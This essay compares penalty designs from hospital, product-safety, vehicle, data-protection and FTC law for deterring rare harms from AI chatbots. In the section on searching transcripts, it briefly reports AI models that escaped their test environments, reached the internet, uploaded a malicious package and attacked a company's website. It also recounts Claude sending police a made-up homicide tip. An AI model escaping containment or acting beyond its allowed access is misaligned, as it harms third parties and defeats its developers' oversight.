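American hospitals have faced something like a rate trigger since October 2014. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, scores hospitals on conditions that patients acquire during their stay, such as infections from catheters and surgical wounds. The quarter of hospitals with the worst scores, between 700 and 800 each year, lose 1% of their Medicare payments for the year.

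The infection measures divide the number of infections by the number expected for the hospital's size and type of patient, so a hospital does not fail merely because it is big. Medicare does not calculate the ratio if the expected number is below one. This is a sensible response to the problem of the small developer, though it means that some hospitals escape that part of the test.

The threshold is less sensible as a model for AI. It always penalizes the worst quarter, so a quarter of hospitals would lose money even if all of them were equally careful, compared with 3% under the fixed trigger above. If every hospital halved its infections, the same number would still be penalized. A hospital barely inside the worst quarter also faces the same penalty as one with a very poor record, so hospitals far from the cutoff in either direction gain little by improving. Among half a dozen leading AI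 developers, the worst quarter would be one or two companies, each with as much to gain from a rival's failures as from its own improvements.

Evaluations have been discouraging. Sankaran and colleagues, in the *BMJ* in 2019, compared hospitals on either side of the cutoff in the programme's first year, which were alike except that some had been penalised. They found no significant difference afterwards in hospital-acquired conditions, readmissions or deaths. The comparison measured only the effect of receiving the penalty, so it could not detect any improvement that the threat of a penalty may have caused at all hospitals.

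Rajaram and colleagues found in *JAMA* in 2015 that the programme more often penalised major teaching hospitals, hospitals with more quality accreditations and hospitals that did better on other measures of care. Sicker patients may explain part of this if the adjustments are incomplete. Another likely reason is that hospitals which test more patients find more infections. The developer with full transcripts faces the same problem, and the hospital industry has far better records than the AI industry.

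Delay may also have weakened the incentive. The first year's penalties were based mainly on infections from 2012 and 2013. A chatbot developer on the same timetable would pay penalties for a model it had already replaced, perhaps more than once.

### After the trigger

A trigger that wrongly hits a careful firm in 3% of years has more than a one-in-four chance of doing so at least once in ten years, and among thirty careful firms it will hit about one every year. That is too often for the trigger to carry a crippling fine. Environmental inspectors face a similar problem when their instruments misread a factory's emissions, and many of them start with a warning. *The use of warnings in the presence of errors* (Rousseau, 2009) found that warnings reduce wrongful prosecutions and keep firms with low compliance costs from overspending to stay clear of the limit. However, some firms with higher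 compliance costs risk polluting until they are warned.

An AI regulator could do more than warn. The first time a developer tripped the trigger, the regulator could read a sample of its transcripts and order it to keep the rest, at little cost to a careful firm and some discomfort to a careless one. It could reserve the higher penalty for a developer that tripped the trigger again the following year. With a trigger of 10 and an expected number of 5, the chances of that are:

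Careful firm: 3.2% × 3.2% ≈ 0.1%

Firm twice as dangerous: 54% × 54% ≈ 29%

Under this form of the rule, the old intuition about repeat offenders also holds for large firms, because the regulator counts bad years instead of injuries. But seven out of ten firms with double the harm would still escape the higher penalty over any two years. The rule therefore has to be combined with an ordinary charge for each proven injury, and the record has to follow the developer from one model to the next, since few models stay in service for two years.

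## Penalties for failing to report: the product safety model

Charges, lawsuits and rate triggers all depend on injuries becoming known, and a product's maker usually hears of them first. American product safety law is built around that fact. When a treadmill or a dehumidifier hurts a few of its many buyers, the maker's main offence is often failing to report a hazard it knew of. The main remedy is a recall, in which the maker repairs, replaces or refunds every unit it sold. A regulator can prove the failure to report from the firm's own files, without showing that the product caused any particular injury. Most claims over chatbots fail because the claimant cannot prove causation.

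### Twenty-four hours to tell the regulator

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that oversees most household goods, has had a 24-hour reporting deadline since March 1974. CPSC (1974) called the new duty unprecedented in the history of consumer protection. The 24 hours start when a company obtains information which reasonably supports the conclusion that a defect could create a substantial risk of injury, even if nobody has been hurt.

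A company that is unsure whether to report may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. After that, according to CPSC's guidance for businesses, the agency presumes that the company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found. It advises companies "when in doubt, report", and keeps most reports confidential unless it files a complaint, reaches a settlement or publishes a safety finding. Many reports do not lead to a recall.

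The maximum penalty is $120,000 for each violation and $17.15 million for any related series, according to CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021). The next inflation adjustment was due by 1 December 2026. For a late report, the Consumer Product Safety Act treats each unit of the product as a separate violation, so the series cap takes over very early:

$17,150,000 / $120,000 ≈ 143 units

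A company that sold 143 dangerous treadmills faces the same maximum as one that sold 143,000.

### What late reporters have paid

In December 2018, Peloton began hearing that its Tread+ treadmill was pulling people, pets and objects under its rear end. By the time it told the Commission, it knew of more than 150 incidents, including 13 injuries and the death of a six-year-old on 3 March 2021. Peloton recalled the treadmill that May. In January 2023 it agreed to pay $19,065,000, according to CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023). CPSC (2023) explained that the penalty could exceed the cap because Peloton's distribution of 38 of the treadmills after the recall was a second, distinct violation.

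If the delay caused one death, valued at $5 million, a $17.15 million penalty satisfies the h/p formula as long as the regulator has at least a 29% chance of detecting the failure to report. That seems plausible for a treadmill, since the family still has the machine and rarely doubts that it caused the harm. In the running example, where the probability of proof is 2%, the penalty would have to be $250 million, about fifteen times the cap.

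Of the cases here, the penalties against Johnson Health Tech, another maker of fitness equipment, come closest to an escalating schedule. The company and a treadmill importer first paid $500,000 over faulty control boards made around 2000 and 2001 (CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Co. and Horizon Fitness Inc. to Pay $500,000 Penalty*). In 2015 Johnson paid $3 million over elliptical machines and other trainers (CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Agrees to Pay $3 Million Civil Penalty* (2015)). In August 2026 its American subsidiary agreed to pay $16.875 million over a treadmill that could speed up or stop by itself (CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026)). The subsidiary had received at least 874 reports of the problem between March 2018 and October 2022, 71 of them involving injuries. It changed its production twice in 2021 to reduce the hazard but still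 did not report it to the Commission.

Each penalty was roughly six times the one before, but at the 2021 maximum, a fourth late report could cost only $275,000 more than the third. The Commission's acting chairman seems to recognize this problem. In *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on $16.875 Million Civil Penalty*, Feldman (2026) said that where money alone is insufficient, the agency is pursuing compliance monitors and other remedies. Johnson must create a permanent product safety post, audit itself every year and send the agency sworn reports for three years.

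Failing to report can also bring criminal penalties that exceed the civil cap, as it did for the Chinese appliance maker Gree. Its dehumidifiers could catch fire, and recall notices eventually linked them to more than 450 fires. Gree's companies paid a civil penalty of $15.45 million in 2016, a record at the time, according to Crowell & Moring's *Silence Isn't Golden*. In 2021 they agreed to a $91 million criminal resolution, the first against any company under the Act (Department of Justice's *Gree Appliance Companies Charged with Failure to Report Dangerous Dehumidifiers*).

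Prosecutors also charged two executives of the American importers, Simon Chu and Charley Loh. By September 2012 both knew about the fires and their duty to report them, but they kept selling for at least six months without reporting. In June 2025 a judge sentenced them to 38 and 40 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*. Both appealed (Cooley's *First Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025)). Their personal fines were $5,000 and $12,000, so prison was clearly the main penalty. Polinsky and Shavell give a reason for using prison even when a company can afford its fine. The company can threaten its staff with nothing worse than lost pay or dismissal, which may be too little to stop someone from withholding a report.

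Critics think the civil cap is far too low. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) calls such penalties a cost of doing business for a multi-billion-dollar company. A one-page summary from the Office of Senator Welch (2026) describes a bill that would abolish the series cap and raise the maximum per violation to $250,000. That would cure one problem and bring back another. Peloton recalled about 125,000 Tread+ machines, so its theoretical maximum would have been:

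125,000 × $250,000 = $31.25 billion

The Illinois fingerprint cases had the same problem, with scans counted instead of treadmills. The Commission would never ask for such a sum, so the real penalty would be whatever it chose to ask for, and its choices have been inconsistent. Feldman complained in 2023 that the agency had no coherent policy on penalties. He pointed to Vornado, a heater maker and repeat offender that had settled a similar case, also involving deaths, for $7.5 million the year before (*Peloton to Pay $19M for Recall Failures*).

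### Penalties held in suspense

Carmakers answer to a different regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They have five working days to tell it about a safety defect once they have identified one, and then they must fix the cars for free. The penalties for lateness have sometimes looked tiny beside the harm. General Motors paid $35 million in 2014, then the legal maximum, for its delay over an ignition switch that could cut out while the car was moving. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths, which works out at about $282,000 each. (The Justice Department collected another $900 million in 2015.)

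NHTSA made most of its penalty conditional for Takata, a Japanese company whose airbag inflators could burst and throw metal at vehicle occupants. By November 2015 regulators had linked certain inflators to seven deaths and dozens of injuries, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Feds hit Takata with fine of up to $200M* (2015), and US deaths later passed two dozen. Takata admitted that it had known of a defect and failed to issue a timely recall. NHTSA also found that Takata had been supplying selective, incomplete or inaccurate data since at least 2009. The Department of Transportation announced a $200 million penalty. Takata owed $70 million in cash, and the other $130 million would fall due only if it broke its commitments or if further violations came to light.

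NHTSA appointed an independent monitor, paid for by Takata, who had access to company documents for five years. According to NHTSA's summary of the order, Takata would owe the deferred sum if the monitor reported any further violation.

The money and the monitor strengthen each other. Suppose that without a monitor the agency would catch a new lapse one time in ten, and with one it would catch half of them:

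Without a monitor: 10% × $130 million = $13 million

With a monitor: 50% × $130 million = $65 million

The suspended penalty has an advantage over a statute that triples the fine for a "subsequent" violation, because the firm knows the exact sum and trigger before it decides whether to comply. It also avoids later arguments about what counts as a repeat.

The suspended penalty has weaknesses too. A clerical error would cost Takata the same $130 million as a concealed death, and once the sum was due, the next lapse would cost nothing extra. The penalty therefore lacks what Polinsky and Shavell call marginal deterrence. In their example, a polluter has a reason to dump one gallon instead of five because the larger amount raises its expected fine from $100 to $500. A regulator could restore some of this deterrence by dividing the suspended sum into portions and making more of it due for more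 serious breaches.

The other weakness is that the firm may be unable to pay. Takata filed for bankruptcy in June 2017, nineteen months into its five-year order, and a suspended penalty does little to deter a firm that cannot pay it. The regulator could instead collect the whole sum at the start, hold it in escrow and return most of it after five years without a violation. For an AI company that spends cash as quickly as Character.AI did, this is probably the only version that would work, though it would also take money that the company could have spent on safety.

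NHTSA used the same idea in November 2024 with Ford, which had been slow to recall cars with faulty rear-view cameras. Ford had to pay $65 million at once, and another $55 million stays deferred until the agency decides that Ford has met its obligations (Transport Topics' *Ford Hit With $165 Million Penalty on Recall Failure*). Ford must spend the remaining $45 million on improving its own compliance, including a system for analysing safety data. This required spending serves more to improve detection than to punish, and it may be the most useful part of the order for harms with a low *p*.

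### Why a firm would turn itself in

To enforce a duty to report, a regulator has to catch firms that withheld information it did not have. In 1994, the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed how a penalty schedule could make firms volunteer that information. Polinsky and Shavell illustrate the idea with a fine of $1,000 and a 10% chance of detection, which give a violator who stays silent an expected fine of $100. If the fine for those who report themselves is $95, or even $99, violators will report themselves, and deterrence hardly changes because the expected fine is almost the same. The authorities also save the cost of finding and proving the violation, and violators who dislike risk benefit from facing a certain fine instead of an uncertain one.

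In the running example, the right penalty for an injury that the developer hides is $250 million, and the chance of proof is 2%. The penalty for an injury it reports should then be just under:

2% × $250 million = $5 million

An honest developer would pay ordinary damages equal to the value of the injury, and the large multiplier would apply only to developers that concealed information. Courts might accept this more readily than a 50-fold penalty for every developer.

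But the discount works only if a developer expects silence to cost more than reporting. With a 2% chance of having to pay, a developer with $50 million in assets expects to lose at most $1 million by staying silent. If the statutory maximum is $1 million, that expected loss falls to $20,000, which is less than a few days of lawyers' time would cost.

Besides a fine, a firm that reports may face bad press, a recall and lawsuits from families who now have evidence. American product safety law reduces some of these risks. The confidentiality rule keeps most reports from the press and claimants' lawyers, at least for a while. Under the agency's Fast Track programme, a firm that starts a recall promptly avoids a formal staff finding that its product was defective. Arnold & Porter's *Consumer Product Safety Notification Requirements* (2008) described a "working model" in which participating firms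 agreed on objective criteria for when to report and received a safe harbour from civil penalties in return. Of these measures, confidentiality is the questionable one, because families might have stopped using the product if they had known about the report.

### The reward for not looking

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the violator knows what it has done, but an AI developer often doesn't, because the evidence is among billions of messages that it hasn't read and can choose not to read. In a 1994 article on corporate crime, the law professor Jennifer Arlen analysed how a company that is liable for whatever its own monitoring uncovers may decide to monitor less.

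Suppose that a developer's system causes 300 injuries a year, that the penalty is $1 million each, and that families prove 2% of them. A review of its transcripts would cost $2 million and identify 100 of the injuries, and what the developer learned would let it halve the number next year. The sums below are in millions of dollars:

| | Does not look | Looks, and pays in full for what it finds | Looks, and pays 2% for what it reports |
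|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The 100 injuries a review would find | 2 | 100 | 2 |
| The other 200 injuries | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Next year's injuries | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 109 | 11 |

If the developer has to pay a full penalty for every known incident, the review is far too expensive. With the discount for self-reporting, the review just breaks even, but only because it leads to a fix. If the review cost $4 million, the developer would be better off not doing it. So the discount has to be larger than Kaplow and Shavell's, or the law has to require the review.

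Under product safety law, the Consumer Product Safety Commission presumes after ten working days that a firm knows what a diligent investigation would have shown, so a firm no longer benefits from ignorance once something has prompted suspicion. Johnson's settlement goes further by requiring the company to review its incident and injury data with the duty to report in mind.

Treadmill owners complain, though, and 874 complaints are hard to overlook. Someone whom a chatbot has steered towards a dangerous dose may never connect the harm to the chatbot, or may have died, so a presumption that depends on warning signs would seldom apply. It would be more practical to specify how many random transcripts, and how many of the detector's alarms, clinicians must read each month. An inspector could check in a day or two whether the developer had done this, so the probability of proof would be close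 to one, and the fine would need to be only somewhat larger than the cost of the review. A modest penalty would be enough for almost no other rule on rare AI harms.

The searches can be very large. In 2026 Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had escaped their test environments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. It found four models that had reached the open internet, about one per 120 million transcripts, and notified everyone affected. Among other things, one had uploaded a malicious software package and another had attacked a real company's website. A law that fined Anthropic for each discovery would reward a developer that never searched, because that developer would have nothing to report.

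### Reporting duties in the AI laws

The AI statutes copy the deadlines of product safety law but not its scope. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours to tell its Department of Financial Services. Both cut the time to 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, sets out the definition that the two laws share. A critical safety incident is one of these:

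- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to them, that lead to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls in a way that materially increases risk

A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot fits none of these. Neither do the 62 scattered injuries a year in the first invented example, because they are not a single incident. A developer could learn that its newest model had stopped referring suicidal users to crisis lines and, under these two laws, have no duty to report it. The Commission's duty covers a defect that *could* injure people, so it would have applied to an equivalent fault in a toaster.

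The two reporting deadlines also start running at different moments. California's starts at discovery, so it never starts if the developer discovers nothing. New York's can start earlier, once the developer has learned facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which is closer to the Commission's presumption. Neither state requires developers to search for incidents. Large developers must publish a framework that covers how they identify incidents, and they can be fined up to $1 million for not following it, but they write the framework themselves. California's law, unlike New York's, also protects certain employees who report dangers, which may do more than the fine to raise the chance that a hidden incident comes out.

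The penalties also have a gap at the lower end. Every frontier developer in California has a duty to report, but the penalty for missing a report applies only to those with more than $500 million in revenue.

New York cannot have fined anyone yet because enforcement begins in January 2027. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, so the Future of Privacy Forum expected it to be the first real test of how such a statute works.

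The European Union's AI Act comes much closer to covering rare harms, because its definition of a serious incident includes a single person's death or serious harm to their health if an AI system directly or indirectly led to it. Providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, must report an incident as soon as they establish a causal link between it and the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit falls to ten days for a death, and to two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately track serious incidents and report them without undue delay.

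"Reasonable likelihood" will be hard to apply to the running example, where the system caused 300 of the 1,300 injuries, or 23%. A developer could argue that a 23% chance falls short of the standard and report none of them. If it reported all 1,300, the regulator would get a thousand false alarms but also its first usable count. Reporting them all is much better, but a company will do so only if a report does not count as an admission of fault. The US Consumer Product Safety Act offers a model, since under it a report of a settled lawsuit is not an admission that the product was defective.

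### The false tip in Philadelphia

Claude's invented homicide tip reached the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026. Anthropic told them about it 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip only after more than two months. Most of the delay came from not having looked, and Anthropic probably had the facts for less than three weeks before it passed them on.

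The police were angriest about this delay, but none of the deadlines above would have shortened it. The incident falls outside the definition California and New York share, because nobody was hurt and the model was not evading Anthropic's controls. Even if it had been covered, California's 15 days would have started only when Anthropic discovered it, so Anthropic could have taken about 80 days to report without breaking the law, or longer if it had looked later.

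A large fine for the tip itself would have been a poor remedy. The tip apparently wasted no detective's time, so *h* was close to zero, and a fine would have punished Anthropic for reviewing its tests and publishing what it found. A deadline of, say, two weeks for reviewing the records of any test that touches the live internet would have addressed the real fault. The rule would also have to specify who must be told. SB 53 and RAISE require reports to a state office, but the people who needed to know in July were those reading the tips.

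## Fines scaled to turnover and past orders: the data protection model

The maximum fine under European data protection law rises with a company's sales, whereas the American product safety cap is the same for a maker with $1 billion in sales as for one with $20 billion. The harms from data leaks are also a little like those from chatbots. Most people whose address leaks suffer no harm they could prove, but a few may lose money to fraud, and they can seldom trace it back to the leak.

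### Two ceilings and a list of factors

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to nearly every organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU. Its Article 83, *General conditions for imposing administrative fines* (2016), sets two maximum fines. The lower is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher, for violating duties such as keeping data secure and reporting data breaches. The other is €20 million or 4%, on the same basis, for violating the basic principles, people's rights or a regulator's order. In both cases, the percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million.

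Turnover can mean the turnover of the whole corporate group. If a parent owns all or nearly all of a subsidiary, regulators may presume that it controls the subsidiary and use the group's combined turnover. A developer would therefore gain nothing by splitting into ten subsidiaries to keep each one low on a doubling schedule.

When setting a fine within the ceiling, the regulator must weigh factors including how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, how many people it affected and how badly, whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, what it did to limit the damage, how far it cooperated, and any relevant previous infringements. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a regulator can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent infringement, so liability for these fines is not strict.

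When the same or linked processing of data breaks several rules, Article 83 also caps the total fine at the maximum for the most serious breach. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023) extend this cap to a company that breaks one rule many times in quick succession, such as one that sends unlawful marketing emails in several waves on one day. The number of people affected makes the case more serious, but regulators do not multiply a fixed sum by the number of emails, the method the Illinois court used for fingerprint scans. Unconnected breaches have no joint limit, so weak website security and an unrelated failure to report a leak can each draw a fine up to its own maximum.

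### The five steps, and Meta's €1.2 billion

The Board, on which all the national regulators sit, wrote its guidelines so that regulators would calculate fines in the same way. The largest GDPR fine so far shows how the method works. In May 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin, fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending European Facebook users' data to the United States. The Court of Justice had found in 2020 that American law did not adequately protect such data from surveillance agencies. The Irish regulator concluded that Meta's contracts did not make up for that, but it did not propose a fine. Other national regulators objected, and the Board ordered the Irish regulator to impose one, using the ranges the Board was about to adopt in its final guidelines.

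First, the regulator decides which conduct it is punishing. Meta's transfers were one continuous practice that broke one article, so the limit on fines for linked conduct made no difference.

Second, it finds a starting amount, based on the type of rule, the seriousness of the breach and the size of the company. A breach of low seriousness starts at up to 10% of the legal maximum, a medium one at 10% to 20%, and a high one at 20% to 100%. Transfers abroad fall under the 4% ceiling. Meta's revenue in 2022 was about €110 billion, and the Board considered the infringement very serious because the transfers were systematic, repetitive and continuous:

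Ceiling: 4% × €110 billion = €4.4 billion

Lowest starting amount: 20% × €4.4 billion = €0.9 billion

Fines for small companies start much lower. In one of the Board's invented examples, a dating app with a turnover of €500,000 has sold sensitive data about its users. The starting range is €4 million to €20 million, but the regulator reduces both figures to 0.25% of their value, giving a range of €10,000 to €50,000.

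Third, the regulator adjusts the fine for the company's past and present behaviour. Previous infringements count for more if they are recent and on the same subject. An old breach on another subject still matters if it happened in the same way, for example because the company ignored its own data protection officer both times. A clean record earns no discount, since obeying the law is the norm. In another invented example, a sports club uses facial recognition at its entrance two years after being fined for fingerprint scanners, and the earlier fine raises the new one from €2 million to €2.6 million. This increase is 30%, whereas New York's AI law allows a tripling for a repeat violation. The Board warns regulators not to treat the percentage as a precedent.

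Fourth, the regulator checks the result against the legal maximum. Fifth, it asks whether the sum is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and adjusts it if not. Here the Board comes close to the economists' formula, writing that deterrence depends on the likelihood of a fine as well as its size, and allowing a "deterrence multiplier". But in the judgment it cites, on the Japanese company Showa Denko's part in a price-fixing cartel, the court approved a multiplier for the company's size, not for its chance of escaping detection. A regulator would still have room to divide by *p*, up to the legal maximum.

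Meta's €1.2 billion fine was 27% of the ceiling and 1.1% of its turnover. The Board does not require regulators to publish the exact starting amount or the effect of each factor. A developer could learn from the decision what range to expect for a serious breach, but the top of that range is five times the bottom.

### Punishing exposure instead of injury

When harm is spread thinly over many people, the data protection model lets the regulator rely on proof of what the company did with the data, and the regulator may count the people whom that conduct could have hurt. No Facebook user, for example, had to show that an American agency had read their messages. In the Board's example of a hospital with faulty access controls, staff had wrongly opened patient files in at least 16 instances. The regulator also considered the 20,000 files that had been open to the wrong people and the 95,000 that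 the same fault might have reached.

A similar rule for chatbots might require developers to test how their systems reply to users in crisis. A developer that skipped the test could then owe a fine based on the number of people it had exposed, and the regulator would not need to establish whether the relative risk was 1.3 or 1.1. But a developer that ran the test would not have breached the rule, so it would owe no fine even if its system injured people.

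Companies must also report most data leaks to a regulator within 72 hours. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) found that European regulators received an average of 443 such reports a day in the year to January 2026, up 22%. Reporting a leak does not admit an infringement, but it does not reduce a fine either, because it is compulsory. The European Commission has proposed requiring reports only for leaks that pose a high risk, and DLA Piper's lawyers think regulators want fewer reports so that they can concentrate on the serious ones. Compulsory reporting of every bad chatbot reply would probably overwhelm a regulator much faster.

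### A ceiling that follows sales

The other advantage is that a large company cannot treat the maximum as small change. But turnover is only a stand-in for harm. Suppose that a developer's system causes 300 extra injuries a year, worth $1.5 billion, because it skipped a required test, and that a regulator would catch the omission half the time. The right penalty is $3 billion. A 4% ceiling permits a fine that large only if the developer's turnover is at least:

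$3 billion / 4% = $75 billion

The maximum fine is $800 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion and $40 million for one with a turnover of $1 billion, although the injuries are the same. A free chatbot can have many users for each dollar of sales, so the ceiling will often be lowest, relative to the harm, for fast-growing companies with little revenue.

Regulators also stay far below the ceiling. In September 2026 the Irish regulator fined Google €403 million over its handling of location data, the regulator's fourth-largest privacy fine according to Fortune's *Google fined €403 million by EU over location data privacy violations* (2026). Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of just over $400 billion in 2025, so the 4% ceiling would have been about $16 billion, and the fine was roughly 3% of that. There is no way to tell whether the fine was large enough, because neither the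 guidelines nor Article 83 requires the regulator to put a value on the harm.

### Seven years to a decision, and longer to payment

Across Europe, regulators imposed about €1.2 billion in GDPR fines in 2025 and €7.1 billion since 2018, by DLA Piper's count. Ireland imposed most of that total. There, a fine is payable only after a court confirms it, and an appeal suspends collection. The Irish Data Protection Commission's table *Fines*, updated in April 2026, lists €4.04 billion in fines and about €20 million collected, or 0.5%. One fine on Facebook accounts for €17 million of the money collected, and every larger fine was under appeal.

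| Company | Year of inquiry | Fine | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 2018 | €225 million, August 2021 | Under appeal in April 2026 |
| Meta (transfers to the US) | 2020 | €1.2 billion, May 2023 | Under appeal in April 2026 |
| TikTok (transfers to China) | 2021 | €530 million, April 2025 | Liability upheld in June 2026, but court overturned the order to suspend transfers |
| Google (location data) | 2020 | €403 million, September 2026 | Challenged in November 2026 |
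| Match (Tinder) | 2020 | €11 million, November 2026 | New decision |

The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026) reports the TikTok ruling, and The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026) reports Google's challenge. Duball reports in *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry* that the conduct in the Google case ended in February 2020. The Tinder case was not difficult. A tool that offered users a copy of their data left some of it out, yet the inquiry took from January 2020 to November 2026 (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

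The 0.5% does not mean that companies escape 99.5% of what they owe. Courts may confirm most of these fines eventually, and The Irish Times' *Meta’s Irish arm sets aside €4bn to deal with data breach fines* (2026) suggests that Meta expects to pay a good deal. The reserve is larger than the €2.6 billion in the April table for Facebook and Instagram fines still under appeal. But a late payment is a smaller one. If Meta can earn 8% a year on its money and no interest runs on the fine, paying €1.2 billion after five years costs it as much as paying this at once:

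€1.2 billion / 1.08⁵ ≈ €820 million

So even a weak appeal is worth filing. The delay also weakens the factor for previous infringements, because a regulator has to take account of the status of the earlier case, which may still be in court when the next one ends.

Italy's data protection regulator fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT in late 2024. In 2025 it fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, mainly for processing data without a legal basis and failing to check users' ages. A Rome court annulled the OpenAI fine on a procedural point on 18 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the judge held that Italy had no authority to judge OpenAI, but did not clear it of the breaches. In cross-border cases, the regulator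 where a company has its main European base normally takes the lead, so a company has some say in who regulates it. OpenAI had no European base when a leak exposed the titles of some users' conversations in March 2023, but it later opened one in Dublin.

### Compensation for fear

Victims who want compensation have to sue under Article 82 of the GDPR, which covers "non-material" damage as well as financial loss. In a series of cases since 2023, the Court of Justice has ruled that claimants must have suffered some damage beyond the breach itself. There is no minimum level of seriousness, and a well-founded fear that criminals will misuse leaked data can qualify. In a September 2025 case against Quirin Privatbank, a German bank, the court accepted that negative feelings such as fear or annoyance can count as damage, provided that the claimant proves them and shows that the breach caused them.

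National courts keep the sums small. In *Dillon* (2025), a case about letters with financial details that went to the wrong person, Ireland's Supreme Court said that claimants who suffer only distress should expect "very, very modest" awards. EU rulings no longer bind English courts, but the Court of Appeal took a similar line on what counts as damage. After a pension administrator posted statements to old addresses, the court held that members could claim for fear of misuse without proving that a stranger had read their statements, as long as the fear was objectively justified.

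Small awards can still add up. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a leak in which strangers had collected data on some 533 million Facebook users, about six million of them in Germany. It held that losing control of one's data was damage in itself and suggested that €100 might be appropriate:

6,000,000 × €100 = €600 million

The Irish regulator fined Meta €265 million for the same leak, but full compensation in Germany alone would have cost more than twice as much. Hardly any of the six million have sued, because a €100 claim is not worth a lawyer's time unless many people sue together. The Court of Justice treats these damages as purely compensatory, so courts cannot increase them to account for people who don't sue.

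These rulings avoid the 23% problem because the claimant does not have to link a fraud to a leak. The fear is itself the injury, and the claimant can testify to it. A user whose private conversations with a chatbot leaked could claim this way, but the parents of a user who died would be claiming for the death and would still have to show what caused it.

### An order first, a penalty second

Some European regulators set penalties in advance for companies that disobey their orders. When the Dutch regulator fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI €30.5 million in 2024, it also issued four orders, with further penalties for ignoring them, according to the European Data Protection Board. Those penalties could exceed €5 million, and Clearview's chief legal officer called the decision "unenforceable", as Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants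 personal liability for CEO* reports. A fine cannot be collected in Europe from a company with no assets there, even if the company is rich at home.

In the United States, an order of this kind is usually the first step. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, but it normally cannot fine a company for a first breach. Some specific rules, such as those on children's privacy, do carry immediate penalties. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, also made it much harder for the agency to recover customers' money. So the FTC typically negotiates an order, which often lasts twenty years. A company that breaks the order owes up to $53,088 per violation, at the 2025 rate, and each day of a continuing breach can count as a separate violation.

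In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly making it public or sharing it. The company settled, and the final order of August 2012 carried no fine. It barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy controls and required a privacy programme and an outside assessment every two years. In 2018 it emerged that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on as many as 87 million users, mostly through a quiz app that their friends had installed. On 24 July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the order and accepted new duties, including a privacy committee on its board and personal certifications by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

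The penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, more than twice what the GDPR's ceiling would have allowed. The formula in the statute did little to determine it. If the FTC had charged the 2019 maximum of $42,530 for each of the 87 million people, the total would have been:

87,000,000 × $42,530 ≈ $3.7 trillion

The actual sum comes to about $57 a person. The commissioners approved the settlement three to two, and the dissenters wanted, among other things, more accountability for Facebook's executives.

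Raising fines for breaking an earlier order is a better form of escalation than counting past incidents, because a company faces the large penalty only after a warning and time to change, and bad luck the first time costs it little. The order also lets the regulator see more of the company's work. A developer that saw a 10% chance of breaking an order and paying $5 billion would treat a first finding as an expected cost of $500 million, even though it had not yet paid anything.

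A company faces almost no penalty for deception before an order is in place, and one that expects to be sold or bankrupt within a few years may never face the penalty for violating an order. That penalty also covers only what the order forbids, so an order about privacy claims would do nothing for users who received dangerous medical advice. Monitoring can also fail. Facebook's outside assessor, PwC, reported in 2017 that the company's privacy controls were working effectively, more than a year after Facebook had learned about Cambridge Analytica. Seven years passed between the order against Facebook and the penalty, which is longer than most AI models stay in service.

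The FTC can shorten the first step. If it wins a contested case and issues an order declaring a practice unlawful, it can send that finding to other companies, and any that knowingly engage in the same practice then face penalties for their first breach. In 2021 it sent notices about fake reviews and misleading endorsements to more than 700 companies. One litigated order against a developer that had overstated its crisis safeguards could put every other developer on notice, but a settlement would not be enough.

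In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported. If the investigations follow the usual course and find deception, they will probably end in an order, and the developers would face large penalties only for what they did afterwards.

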